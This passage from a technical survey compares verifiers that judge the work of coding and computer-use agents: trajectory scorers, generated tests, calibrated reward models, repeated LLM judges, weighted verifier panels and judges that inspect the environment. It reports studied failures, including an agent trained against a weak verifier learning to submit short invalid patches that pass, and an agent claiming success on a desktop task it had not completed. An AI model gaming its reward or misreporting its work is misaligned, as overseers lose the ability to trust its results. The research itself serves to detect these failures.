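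Pan and colleagues also trained verifiers for MoatlessTools, a more rigid system that leads the model through fixed stages. There, a 7B verifier stopped improving results after four attempts per task, while a 32B verifier was still improving them at eight.

### Why tests and trajectory scores complement each other

Jain and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among 26 attempts by their own agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 34.4% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4%. Choosing by tests solved 43.7%, and choosing with a 14B trajectory scorer, trained in much the same way as Pan and colleagues' verifier, solved 42.8%. Both methods levelled off quickly, and each recovered about 30% of the gap between 34.4% and 64.4%. Combining them solved 51.0% of the problems, which recovered 55% of the gap.

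The tests' main weakness was that they often gave patches tied scores. Among the patches that passed the most of the project's existing tests, each patch's score was the number of generated tests it passed. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the wrong ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, so they passed even on the unrepaired code. Others contained errors and failed even on the official fix. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning that wrong patches passed them and correct ones failed.

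The trajectory scorer rarely gives two attempts the same score, but it relies on the agent's own account of its work. When Jain and colleagues trained a scorer on the patch alone, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, so the rest of the trajectory contains useful information. But it can also mislead the scorer. In one failed attempt on SymPy, a mathematics library, the scorer's attention was highest on passages where the agent said that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked.

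The combined method keeps only the attempts with the highest trajectory scores, then ranks them by the number of tests passed plus the trajectory score. Since the trajectory score lies between 0 and 1, it only breaks ties. Test results can therefore outweigh an agent's confident summary, and the initial filter removes many poor patches before a toxic test can raise their rank. Without that filter, accuracy was 49.8%.

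With the project's existing tests and no generated ones, the combination still reached 47.4%, so the existing tests accounted for more than half of the improvement over the trajectory scorer.

### What 100,000 trajectories buy

Shum and colleagues kept Pan and colleagues' yes/no score but changed almost everything else. They ran two of Alibaba's coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks from about 170 projects, producing more than 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable. They trained a model on these with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. To test it, they ran each agent 32 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which gave 16,000 trajectories per agent.

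They also trained versions of the verifier on smaller samples. Accuracy could fall as the number of attempts grew when the verifier had fewer than 5,000 training examples, but it generally rose with more than 20,000. Most of the improvement came from the first 25,000 examples, and increasing the number to 100,000 added little. In their explanation, accuracy can fall because each extra attempt may produce a trajectory unlike anything in the training data, and a single wrong attempt with an inflated score is enough to fail the task.

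More training data also made the scores more trustworthy. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about 0.07 with 100,000, and the scores of correct and wrong attempts overlapped less.

Pan and colleagues' steady gains with only 2,636 examples seem to contradict this curve, but two thirds of their successful examples came from the same agent that the verifier judged. Shum and colleagues tested Pan and colleagues' verifier on their own newer agents, along with two verifiers from DeepSWE, a 2025 coding agent whose developers built on Jain and colleagues' designs. The table shows the accuracy with 32 attempts and, in brackets, the AUC for the trajectory scorers.

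| Verifier | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Pan and colleagues | 51.2% (0.776) | 65.4% (0.752) |
| DeepSWE, trajectory scorer | 53.2% (0.758) | 66.2% (0.740) |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% (0.783) | 74.6% (0.768) |

SWE-RM added 10.4 points for one agent and 7.6 for the other, while Pan and colleagues' verifier did slightly worse than no verifier. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) also reports that trained critics of unfinished trajectories can be sensitive to a change of agent model or scaffold.

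Part of SWE-RM's lead on the two Qwen agents comes from having trained on data from both. On OpenHands-LM-32B, an agent that supplied none of its training data, SWE-RM led DeepSWE's trajectory scorer by 4.2 points (48.8% to 44.6%), about half its lead on the Qwen agents. This smaller lead is still sizeable, and it is probably a better guide to how much the larger training set would help with someone else's agent.

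The AUCs hardly reflect any of this. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-RM differs from Pan and colleagues' verifier by 0.007 in AUC but by 10.8 points in accuracy. Shum and colleagues pooled all 16,000 trajectories to compute the AUC, so it barely reflects how well a verifier chooses among trajectories for the same task.

The mix of successes and failures in the training data affected the verifier's calibration much more than its selections. Shum and colleagues held the number of examples fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, calibration error ranged from 0.080 to 0.349, while accuracy stayed between 60.2% and 62.0%. The 2:1 ratio gave the best calibration for both agents, perhaps partly because both succeed more often than they fail, so a verifier trained mostly on failures would tend to score them too low.

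The choice of training tasks affected selection somewhat more. Qwen3-Coder-Flash reached 61.2% when the verifier was trained on SWE-rebench's tasks alone or on a mixture of three task sets, but 58.4% when it was trained on SWE-smith, whose bugs are mostly artificial.

### Longer contexts

Most earlier verifiers could read up to 32,000 tokens. That was enough for the training data used by Pan and colleagues, in which successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude averaged about 19,000 tokens, but not for the runs of newer agents. Shum and colleagues measured how many trajectories fit within each context length and how accurately verifiers selected from 32 attempts.

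| Context length (tokens) | Trajectories the verifier could score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The verifier can't score a trajectory that exceeds its context limit, so the system can't pick it. With a 16,000-token limit, the verifier could score almost no trajectories, and accuracy was about the same as for a single attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which seems to be the agent in this test. Much of the 7.6-point increase therefore comes from being able to score the trajectories at all. The experiment doesn't show whether a verifier scores more accurately when it reads the whole trajectory rather than an excerpt.

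Half of the increase came after the verifier could already score 88% of trajectories. Shum and colleagues note that the longest trajectories tend to come from difficult tasks. Correct attempts are rarer on those tasks, so leaving out a few long trajectories can remove the only correct ones. The gain from the last increase in context length is harder to explain, because the verifier could score only about 80 more trajectories, yet the result rose by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Some of that gain may be noise.

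The longer context costs memory: a 256,000-token verifier needs about twice as much as a 32,000-token one.

### Equal at selection, unequal as rewards

The central finding of *SWE-RM* (Shum et al.) is that verifiers almost equally good at selection can give very different results as rewards in reinforcement learning. When used for selection, early verifier A raised accuracy by 4.7 points and early verifier B by 4.5. The agent improved smoothly with A as the reward, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

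Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the agent's weights is

update = average of (score × direction that makes the attempt more likely).

Training with verifier scores as rewards reinforces a wrong attempt that scores 0.6 more strongly than a correct one that scores 0.4, even if a third attempt scores 0.9 and would be selected over both. A wrong attempt outscores a correct one in a fraction 1 − AUC of all pairs containing one of each.

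Shum and colleagues also argue that a perfectly calibrated verifier gives the same average update as the true labels would. This doesn't follow, since a perfectly calibrated verifier can still give every attempt at a task the same score. Their own training method weakens the link further. It samples 16 attempts per task and converts each reward into

advantage = (reward − average reward for the task) / standard deviation for the task.

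If the verifier's score is the whole reward, adding 0.2 to every score for a task changes nothing, though it can make the scores badly calibrated. Calibration errors matter here only if they differ between attempts at the same task, and the usual calibration error metric doesn't measure these differences.

The experiment also can't separate the possible causes. Both verifiers had 20,000 training examples, but verifier A's came from several agents and task sets, with two successes per failure, while verifier B's came from Claude's attempts at one task set, with four failures per success. So the collapse is good evidence that selection gains don't predict how well a verifier will work as a reward, but weaker evidence that AUC and calibration do. *CodeScaler* had also found that selection gains don't predict this on coding problems without an agent.

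For the main training run, Shum and colleagues combined the finished SWE-RM verifier with tests. The reward was the verifier's score, plus 1 if the patch passed the tests and minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. A passing attempt never earned less than a failing one, and the verifier's score ranked attempts with the same test result. The trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, versus 51.8% for an agent trained with tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, the agent improved faster at first but ended up solving fewer tasks than with both.

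The trained agents were also tested on four other benchmarks. A reward model trained on 5,000 of Claude's attempts was about as good at selection but had a lower AUC and poorer calibration.

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
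| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combination beats tests alone by only 1.5 to 3 points, but it does so on all five benchmarks. All five evaluate the same two trained agents, so they provide little evidence of how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a gain of similar size with a different kind of score in *SWE-TRACE*. One model wrote a rubric for each issue, covering details such as which files should change and how many steps are reasonable. A reward model then scored the finished trajectory against the rubric. Adding this score to the test result raised a 30B agent from 61.1% to 63.5% and a 4B agent from 36.2% to 38.9%, and both agents used about 10% fewer tokens.

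Han and colleagues also used the scorer to choose the 30B agent's next action at each step, which raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% and took 37 minutes per issue. Running several complete attempts in parallel and choosing among them gave 69.9% and took 64 minutes per issue.

### A verifier that predicts the test report

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes/no score with a prediction of what the tests would report. Its 32B verifier reasons through the effect of a patch, writes a report of which tests would pass or fail, and then gives a verdict of 0 or 1. The system averages three verdicts per attempt.

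With eight attempts per task, this raised their agent's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two older trajectory scorers, choosing among attempts by the same agent, reached 59.4% (Jain and colleagues' 14B verifier) and 59.6% (a 32B verifier from OpenHands, an open-source agent project). Jain and colleagues' verifier levelled off after about five attempts and the OpenHands verifier fluctuated after three, while the new verifier was still improving at eight. Sun, Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated test run, which makes the verifier work through the code's behavior in detail.

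The comparison is unfair, however, because the new verifier's input includes the official fix, the benchmark's own tests, and a summary of the bug that another model wrote with access to the fix. The older verifiers had none of these, and neither would anyone working on a new bug. The result shows that a model can replace running known tests, which is useful when a project is hard to install, but it doesn't show that predicting a report is a better way to judge a patch when the tests don't exist.

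Even with the official fix to compare against, the 32B verifier correctly judged only 75.4% of held-out trajectories, and a 72B version 77.0%. GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model not specifically trained for the task, scored 76.8%.

Reasoning and training data both affected accuracy more than model size did. With 4,000 training examples, the 32B verifier's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 71.2% when it wrote out its reasoning before judging. The final version, trained on 21,000 examples, reached the 75.4% above, but that figure comes from a separate comparison.

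The version without reasoning also failed as a training reward. After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the agent's trajectories became far shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the verifier passed. With the reasoning version, training stayed stable and raised the agent from 52.0% to 55.0%.

### Verifiers that explain their verdicts

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a 30B verifier that writes an analysis of the trajectory before giving its verdict. They used one of the largest training sets so far, about 119,000 trajectories. For 10,390 of them, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explained what made the difference. The verifier first learned to imitate these explanations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the remaining trajectories, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for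 a wrong one.

On 43,445 trajectories from issues outside the training set, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. About 66% of those trajectories were successes, so a verifier that always answered "yes" would also have scored 66%. The true-accept and false-accept rates are more informative:

| Version | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted |
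|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 67% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85% | 36% |

The original model had recognised only 51 of 14,704 failures, so imitation taught it to reject failed attempts. Reinforcement learning on ten times as much data then mostly reduced how often it rejected correct ones. The false-accept rate, which matters most on hard tasks, barely changed. If these rates held on a task where one attempt in twenty is correct, at most about 11% of the attempts the model accepted would be correct.

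Accuracy also varied with the source of the tasks, from 82% on SWE-smith to 62% on R2E-Gym, where always answering "yes" would have scored 68%. Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym's smaller share of the data may explain the lower accuracy. All the trajectories came from one agent, and they excluded any longer than 64,000 tokens, although SWE-RM made half of its gain beyond that length. They have not yet tested whether the verifier helps an agent solve more tasks.

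A verifier can add little accuracy when the agent is already strong. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of SWE-bench Verified without a verifier, and always choosing the best of three attempts would have given 82.2%. Kwok and colleagues' untrained judging method reached 75.9%, capturing about 6% of the possible gain. *SWE-VERIFIER* instead proposes a 4B model that checks selected actions while the agent works. Without training, this model raised accuracy to 76.9%. One version trained on 30,000 labelled actions also reached 76.9%, but it checked 0.45% of the agent's steps, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model, and the extra cost fell from 20% to 5%.

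## Does more computation per check help?

A team that can't collect 100,000 trajectories to train a verifier can still use more computation per check with an existing model. The team can take finer scores from the model, repeat the judgment, or use several models. None of these methods runs code, though verifiers with tools can.

### Averaging over possible scores

Kwok and colleagues built LLM-as-a-Verifier on an ordinary language model with no extra training. The model receives the task, one criterion and two trajectories, and grades each trajectory on a 20-step scale. The grades are letters, so that the system can look up the probability the model gives to each one. The score is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities:

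score = average over criteria and repeats of [ Σ P(grade) × value of grade ].

Suppose the model gives one trajectory a 60% chance of grade 15 and a 40% chance of 14, and gives another a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 16. A standard judge keeps only the most likely grade and scores both 15, but their expected scores are 14.6 and 15.4.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The failed attempt took its reference output from a modified copy of the database. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed this problem but described it mildly. On a five-point scale, it gave both attempts the same grade in 88 of 100 readings and preferred the successful one in the other 12. Using expected scores, which weight each possible grade by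 the probability the verifier assigned to it, ranked the successful attempt higher in 69 readings, and in 77 with a 20-point scale. Breaking the ties at random would have given only about 56, so the probabilities discarded by using a single grade contained useful information about this pair.

### Finer grades, more readings, more criteria

Kwok and colleagues then varied three settings and measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. The attempts came from a sample of 200 Terminal-Bench trajectories by agents with different harnesses.

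| Setting | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grades used | 73.1% (1) | 77.5% (20) |
| Number of readings averaged | 74.7% (1) | 77.5% (16) |
| Number of criteria | 75.2–76.4% (any one) | 78.3% (3 together) |

The benefit of finer grades is probably smaller than it looks, because this measure counts a tie as a failure, whereas a real system would break the tie and be right about half the time. Kwok and colleagues tested finer grades with GPT-5.5, which doesn't reveal its token probabilities, so they passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and took the probabilities from there. With one reading, the resulting grades were right on 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But the whole-number scores tied on 10.9% of pairs, and counting each tie as half a success raises their accuracy to 80.4%, which removes the finer grades' advantage. With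 16 readings, the finer grades again have no advantage (81.2%, against 81.6% for whole-number scores with ties counted as half).

The test also suggests that using a better model helps more than adding readings. One reading based on GPT-5.5's reasoning beat the average of 16 readings by Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

Repetition has a limit because it removes only one kind of error. A verifier's score for an attempt can be written as

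score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias is the same every time the model reads the attempt and the noise changes. Averaging K readings divides the variance of the noise by K, so 16 readings reduce its typical size to a quarter. The bias stays as it was. For the database query, where 77% of readings ranked the right attempt higher, a majority of nine readings would be right about 97% of the time. For a pair that the model ranks correctly in only 40% of readings, a majority of nine would be right only 27% of the time. Repetition therefore helps on pairs that the model usually gets right and hurts on the others, and it stops paying once the noise is small. In a test on videos of robots, accuracy rose from 81.5% with one reading to 87.4% with eight and then levelled off.

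Asking different questions could also reduce the bias. The three criteria were whether the attempt met every requirement, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of errors. If a confident summary misleads the model on the first question, the model may still detect an error message when asked about the logs. Using all three criteria scored 1.9 points higher than using the best single one, but it also took three times as many readings, which could account for some of the gain.

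### How much of this reaches the agent

In the agent experiments, Kwok and colleagues combined all three settings. They used 20 grades and eight repeats for each of three criteria, which makes 24 readings per pair of attempts.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Single attempt | Verifier's pick | Coverage | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
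| SWE-bench Verified | 1 each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is three tasks out of 89, which is small enough to be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the single-attempt figure is an average over Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8%, so someone already using it would gain only 1.4 points, or seven tasks, by running two more agents and making 72 readings per task. On MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

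With two attempts, the verifier would have recovered about 57% of the possible gain if it had ranked pairs from these agents as well as it ranked those in the 200-trajectory sample. The actual shares were probably lower partly because the verifier had to choose among more attempts, in batches of three or five. On Terminal-Bench, all the attempts also came from one agent, so they may have been more alike than attempts from several harnesses.

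The gain was much larger for a weaker agent with more attempts. This agent's single-attempt accuracy on Terminal-Bench was 52.6%. With 20 attempts per task, comparing every pair raised accuracy to 67.4% and took 13,111 comparisons. An earlier method called V1 reached 64.6% with 1,400 comparisons, which is about four fifths of the gain for a tenth of the comparisons. Kwok and colleagues' own shortcut compares each attempt with two others, picks the leaders, and then compares every attempt with them. It reached 67.1% with 9,630 comparisons.

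Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly modest model, was the verifier for both benchmarks in the table. The results therefore show what one such model can gain from extra computation per check, but provide no evidence about the effect of verifier size.

The finer scores can also help in training. When Kwok and colleagues added them to the usual reward for correct answers, Qwen3-8B needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

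### When more checks lower precision

A system that accepts or rejects attempts can check each one several times and take a majority vote. Iyengar worked out when this makes the accepted attempts less reliable. In Iyengar's model, each attempt has its own probability q of passing a single check. With many checks, the majority vote will almost always accept an attempt if q is above one half and reject it if q is below one half. Voting therefore reinforces the more likely verdict on each attempt, even when that verdict is wrong.

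Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates for one check, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k checks. The odds form of the precision ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio of these two rates, so k checks lower the ceiling exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

Voting hurts when it increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. In an invented example, half of all attempts are correct, and each correct attempt passes a check 90% of the time. Some wrong attempts are convincing and pass 80% of the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. If three in five wrong attempts are convincing, going from one check to nine lowers the ceiling from 64% to 63%. If only one in five is convincing, the same change raises it from 82% to 84%.

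Iyengar tested the condition on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sending each check to one of eight LLM judges at random. With nine checks instead of one, the results were:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | ×1.05 | ×0.75 |
| Change in correct answers accepted | ×1.03 | ×1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72% either way | 57% to 64% |
| Change in accuracy, 4 to 64 attempts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

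On MATH-500, the judges met the condition for harm because most of them accepted many of the same wrong answers. The harm was tiny, though, so the extra checks mainly wasted money. On GPQA, the judges' errors were more scattered, and voting removed a quarter of the false accepts. Neither benchmark involves agents, but a team with an agent could test whether its own judge meets the condition by running it several times on a sample of labelled attempts.

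### Several verifiers at once

Different verifiers may have different biases, so a panel could correct errors that repeating one verifier would not. For *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) wrote 20 prompts for two small models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Under each prompt, a model gives a true-or-false verdict on one aspect of an answer, such as its logic or units, using a specified method, such as checking step by step. The system submits the answer with the most approvals.

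One study tested eight models on mathematics, general knowledge, science and short programming problems, with 16 answers per question. Accuracy mostly rose as the number of verifiers grew, by up to 10 points for large models and 20 for small ones, with diminishing returns. With 256 answers per MATH problem, Gemini-1.5-Flash rose from 52.7% to 69%, while majority voting and a reward model both levelled off at around 61%. But on the programming problems, the panel of verifiers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94% to 92%, a difference of two questions.

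Lifshitz and colleagues found that the panel of verifiers did slightly better on average than the single best verifier asked the same number of times. They tested four models on two benchmarks, and the panel won seven of the eight comparisons. Its average lead was 1.2 points on general knowledge and 1.5 points on science. The science benchmark had only 100 questions, and its results for individual models ranged from 8 points better to 6 points worse.

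Adding more verifiers didn't always help, either. Lifshitz and colleagues used a separate set of questions to choose which of the 20 verifiers to include for each subject. Every verifier's vote counted equally, so a poor verifier had as much influence as a good one. Using all 20 was never better than using the chosen ones, and it was up to 4 points worse.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which weights each verifier by its estimated reliability. Weaver uses 33 reward models and LLM judges, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The hard part is estimating each verifier's reliability when almost none of the answers have labels.

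Weaver does this by looking at how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into accept or reject. If p is the share of correct answers, and verifiers i and j make their mistakes independently, then

P(i accepts) = p·tᵢ + (1 − p)·fᵢ

P(both accept) = p·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢ·fⱼ,

where t and f are again the true-accept and false-accept rates. The left-hand sides can be counted without labels, and a few labelled questions give an estimate of p. With 33 verifiers there are far more equations than unknown rates, so Weaver looks for the rates that fit them best. This works only if most of the verifiers are better than chance, since the equations can't otherwise distinguish good verifiers from bad ones.

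Weaver then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f for each verifier that accepts it and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for each one that rejects it. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, and a good verifier (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) accepts an answer that a poor one (t = 0.6, f = 0.5) rejects. The good verifier multiplies the odds by 9 and the poor one by 0.8, so the probability that the answer is correct rises from 30% to 76%, whereas the two would cancel out in an equal vote.

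Saad-Falcon and colleagues generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Averaged over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.4% | 0% |
| Equal average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 71.6% | 14% |
| Majority vote on the answer | 72.2% | 16% |
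| One highly ranked reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Coverage | 91.9% | 100% |

Averaging ten reward models with equal weights did worse than using one good reward model, and Multi-Agent Verification did no better than a majority vote. If Weaver's score holds up, weighting the verifiers matters much more than having many of them.

There are reasons to doubt that Weaver's headline result fully holds up. Weaver discards verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything, and in a comparison of discarding rules, the best single rule averaged 85.2%. The headline score therefore seems to depend on choosing a rule for each benchmark. The more serious problem is with GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1%, but Iyengar used Weaver's released scores on what seems to be the same set of questions and got 43%, roughly what a single attempt achieves. The two papers agree on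 about 93% for MATH-500, so the mathematics result is safer to rely on until someone explains the gap on GPQA.

In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, going from the best single verifier to as many as 15 raised accuracy by up to 8.5 points. Later additions helped less because they tended to make the same mistakes as earlier verifiers on hard questions. Taking several scores from each verifier helped only a little.

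Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for checking. They trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so a new kind of task would probably need a new small model.

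### Splitting a budget between attempts and checks

Every check uses computation that could have gone towards another attempt. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied this trade-off with generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The same model wrote the solutions and the checks. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

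C = S(1 + λV),

measured in solutions. Their trained verifiers wrote checks up to twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. Checking eight solutions 32 times each then costs as much as writing 520 solutions.

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems, checking solutions took 8 times as much total computation to match the accuracy of majority voting, which needs no verifier, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. Checking took more computation even though, with 32 checks per solution, it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. It helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, it nearly doubled the accuracy of majority voting but used 256 times as much computation.

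For larger budgets, Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy for many combinations of S and V, found the best combination at each budget, and fitted power laws, S ∝ Cᵃ and V ∝ Cᵇ.

| Model (MATH) | a (solutions) | b (checks per solution) | With ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7× the solutions, 2.5× the checks |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6× the solutions, 2.1× the checks |
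| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9× the solutions, 2.7× the checks |

All three models did best when the number of solutions grew faster than the number of checks, but the growth exponents differ enough that one model's rule may not suit another. The exponents also depend on the verifier. After being trained as a verifier, Llama-3.1-8B matched the untrained version's accuracy with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation. Singhi and colleagues expect better verifiers to need fewer checks.

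Iyengar tested an adapted version of the 0.57 and 0.39 rule with the panel of eight judges, counting each check as using as much computation as an answer. The rule came within 0.05 points of the best split on MATH-500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Always using one check lost 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA, while always using nine lost 1.7 and 3.8. Iyengar instead proposes measuring the agent and the verifier on a small labelled sample and calculating the split from the results. This method lost at most about 0.1 points on either benchmark.

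Another option is to use less computation per check. A discriminative verifier outputs a score without writing any reasoning, so it needs very little computation compared with generating a solution. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that such verifiers can be weak on their own but work well combined with majority voting. On a fixed compute budget, the combination beat generative verification by up to 15.3% on AIME 2025.

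Coding agents can't easily use that combination, because a majority vote needs matching answers and two correct patches are rarely identical. An agent may also take dozens of steps to produce an attempt, while a verifier can read the finished trajectory in one pass. If a check uses a tenth as much compute as an attempt, ten attempts with ten checks each use as much as 20 unchecked attempts. At Singhi and colleagues' ratio, they would use as much as 210. Repeated checks may therefore be a better use of compute for agents than these mathematics results suggest, provided that the verifier's errors are mostly random.

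## Does a verifier do better when it can run its own checks?

A verifier that only reads an agent's trajectory can't find evidence that isn't in it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on Do Not Disturb mode on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success anyway. The paper's verifier, VAGEN, could use the computer itself. It took a new screenshot, which still showed a notification, then opened the panel, found the switch off, and confirmed this with a few commands.

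The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title term for judges that base their verdicts on explicit checks, not just on repeated overall scores. A judge may run these checks to gather evidence, test a specific point or re-examine an earlier finding.

### What a trajectory leaves out

A screenshot of the right window can still hide a mistake, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an LLM judge that worked from the agent's screenshots agreed with human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while hard-coded checks that read the application's exact state agreed on 113. Those checks already specified where to look, so the comparison shows how much the evidence missing from screenshots matters, but not whether a model could find it unaided.

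Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested whether judges do better when they can inspect the results of an agent's work. They used 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web research, file and database work, and office software. They restored the files, databases and applications to the state the agent left them in, and gave the judges tools to inspect them. Compared with judges that only read text, F1 rose by 0.13 on average, but reached only 0.72 out of 1. F1 combines the share of accepted attempts that are correct with the share of correct attempts that are accepted.

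The record still matters. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) found that judges that read the record and judges that inspected the final state missed different cases of harm.

### Agents that use a computer

VAGEN starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, from which another model has removed the agent's plans and reasoning. If it can't reach a verdict from these, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the computer only after that.

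Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on attempts at 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model for every verifier. VAGEN's verdicts matched human labels on 92.9% of the attempts, compared with 87.3% for ProRe, an earlier verifier that also inspects the environment, and 84.7% for the best judge that only read the trajectory.

These verifiers differ in more than their access to the computer, so a more informative test is to remove VAGEN's tools for inspecting the computer and leave everything else unchanged. Without those tools, its accuracy against the benchmark's own scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. Accuracy fell to 79.4% when VAGEN lost only the ability to operate the interface, and to 82.0% when it lost only the command line and Python. (Accuracy is lower against the scripts than against the human labels because the scripts reject some valid solutions, such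 as a photo named "Mount Huashan.jpg" when the required name was "Mount Hua.jpg".) Python also helped Zhang and colleagues' verifier on mathematics problems.

Some of VAGEN's advantage could come from doing more work, since it took 17 steps per attempt with the inspection tools and 6 without them. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by comparing methods with the same number of verification passes. Adding visual evidence improved the verifier's agreement with the reference labels more than repeating the same kind of check did. This suggests that new evidence helps more than extra passes, although the methods may still have used different amounts of computation.

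VeriCUA also reduces false accepts. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of failed attempts, compared with 27.9% for a judge given screenshots and 25.9% for a model-written checking program. It also accepted fewer correct attempts than the screenshot judge (71.3% against 75.0%), partly because it abstained on 22% of attempts and abstentions count as rejections. Even so, the ratio of its true-accept rate to its false-accept rate, which sets the precision ceiling, was 5.1, compared with 2.7 for the screenshot judge.

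VAGEN's better judgments also raised the agent's success rate. When VAGEN chose among the agent's attempts, five attempts per task achieved the same success rate as eight with other verifiers. Using VAGEN as the reward in reinforcement learning raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small computer-use agent, from 22.4% to 34.3%. Using ProRe instead raised it to 30.5%.

A verifier can inspect an environment only while it still exists, and a careless check can alter the evidence. When Cui and colleagues ran several checks on one attempt, they told VAGEN to read files and settings but not change them, so they didn't have to restore the computer before each check.

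### From claims to a verdict

Sun and colleagues' system, Agent-as-a-Verifier, divides the work among six roles, all played by a language model. An extractor reads the task, the record and the final answer, then lists the agent's claims and how they depend on one another. It finishes before any check runs, so the results can't influence what gets checked.

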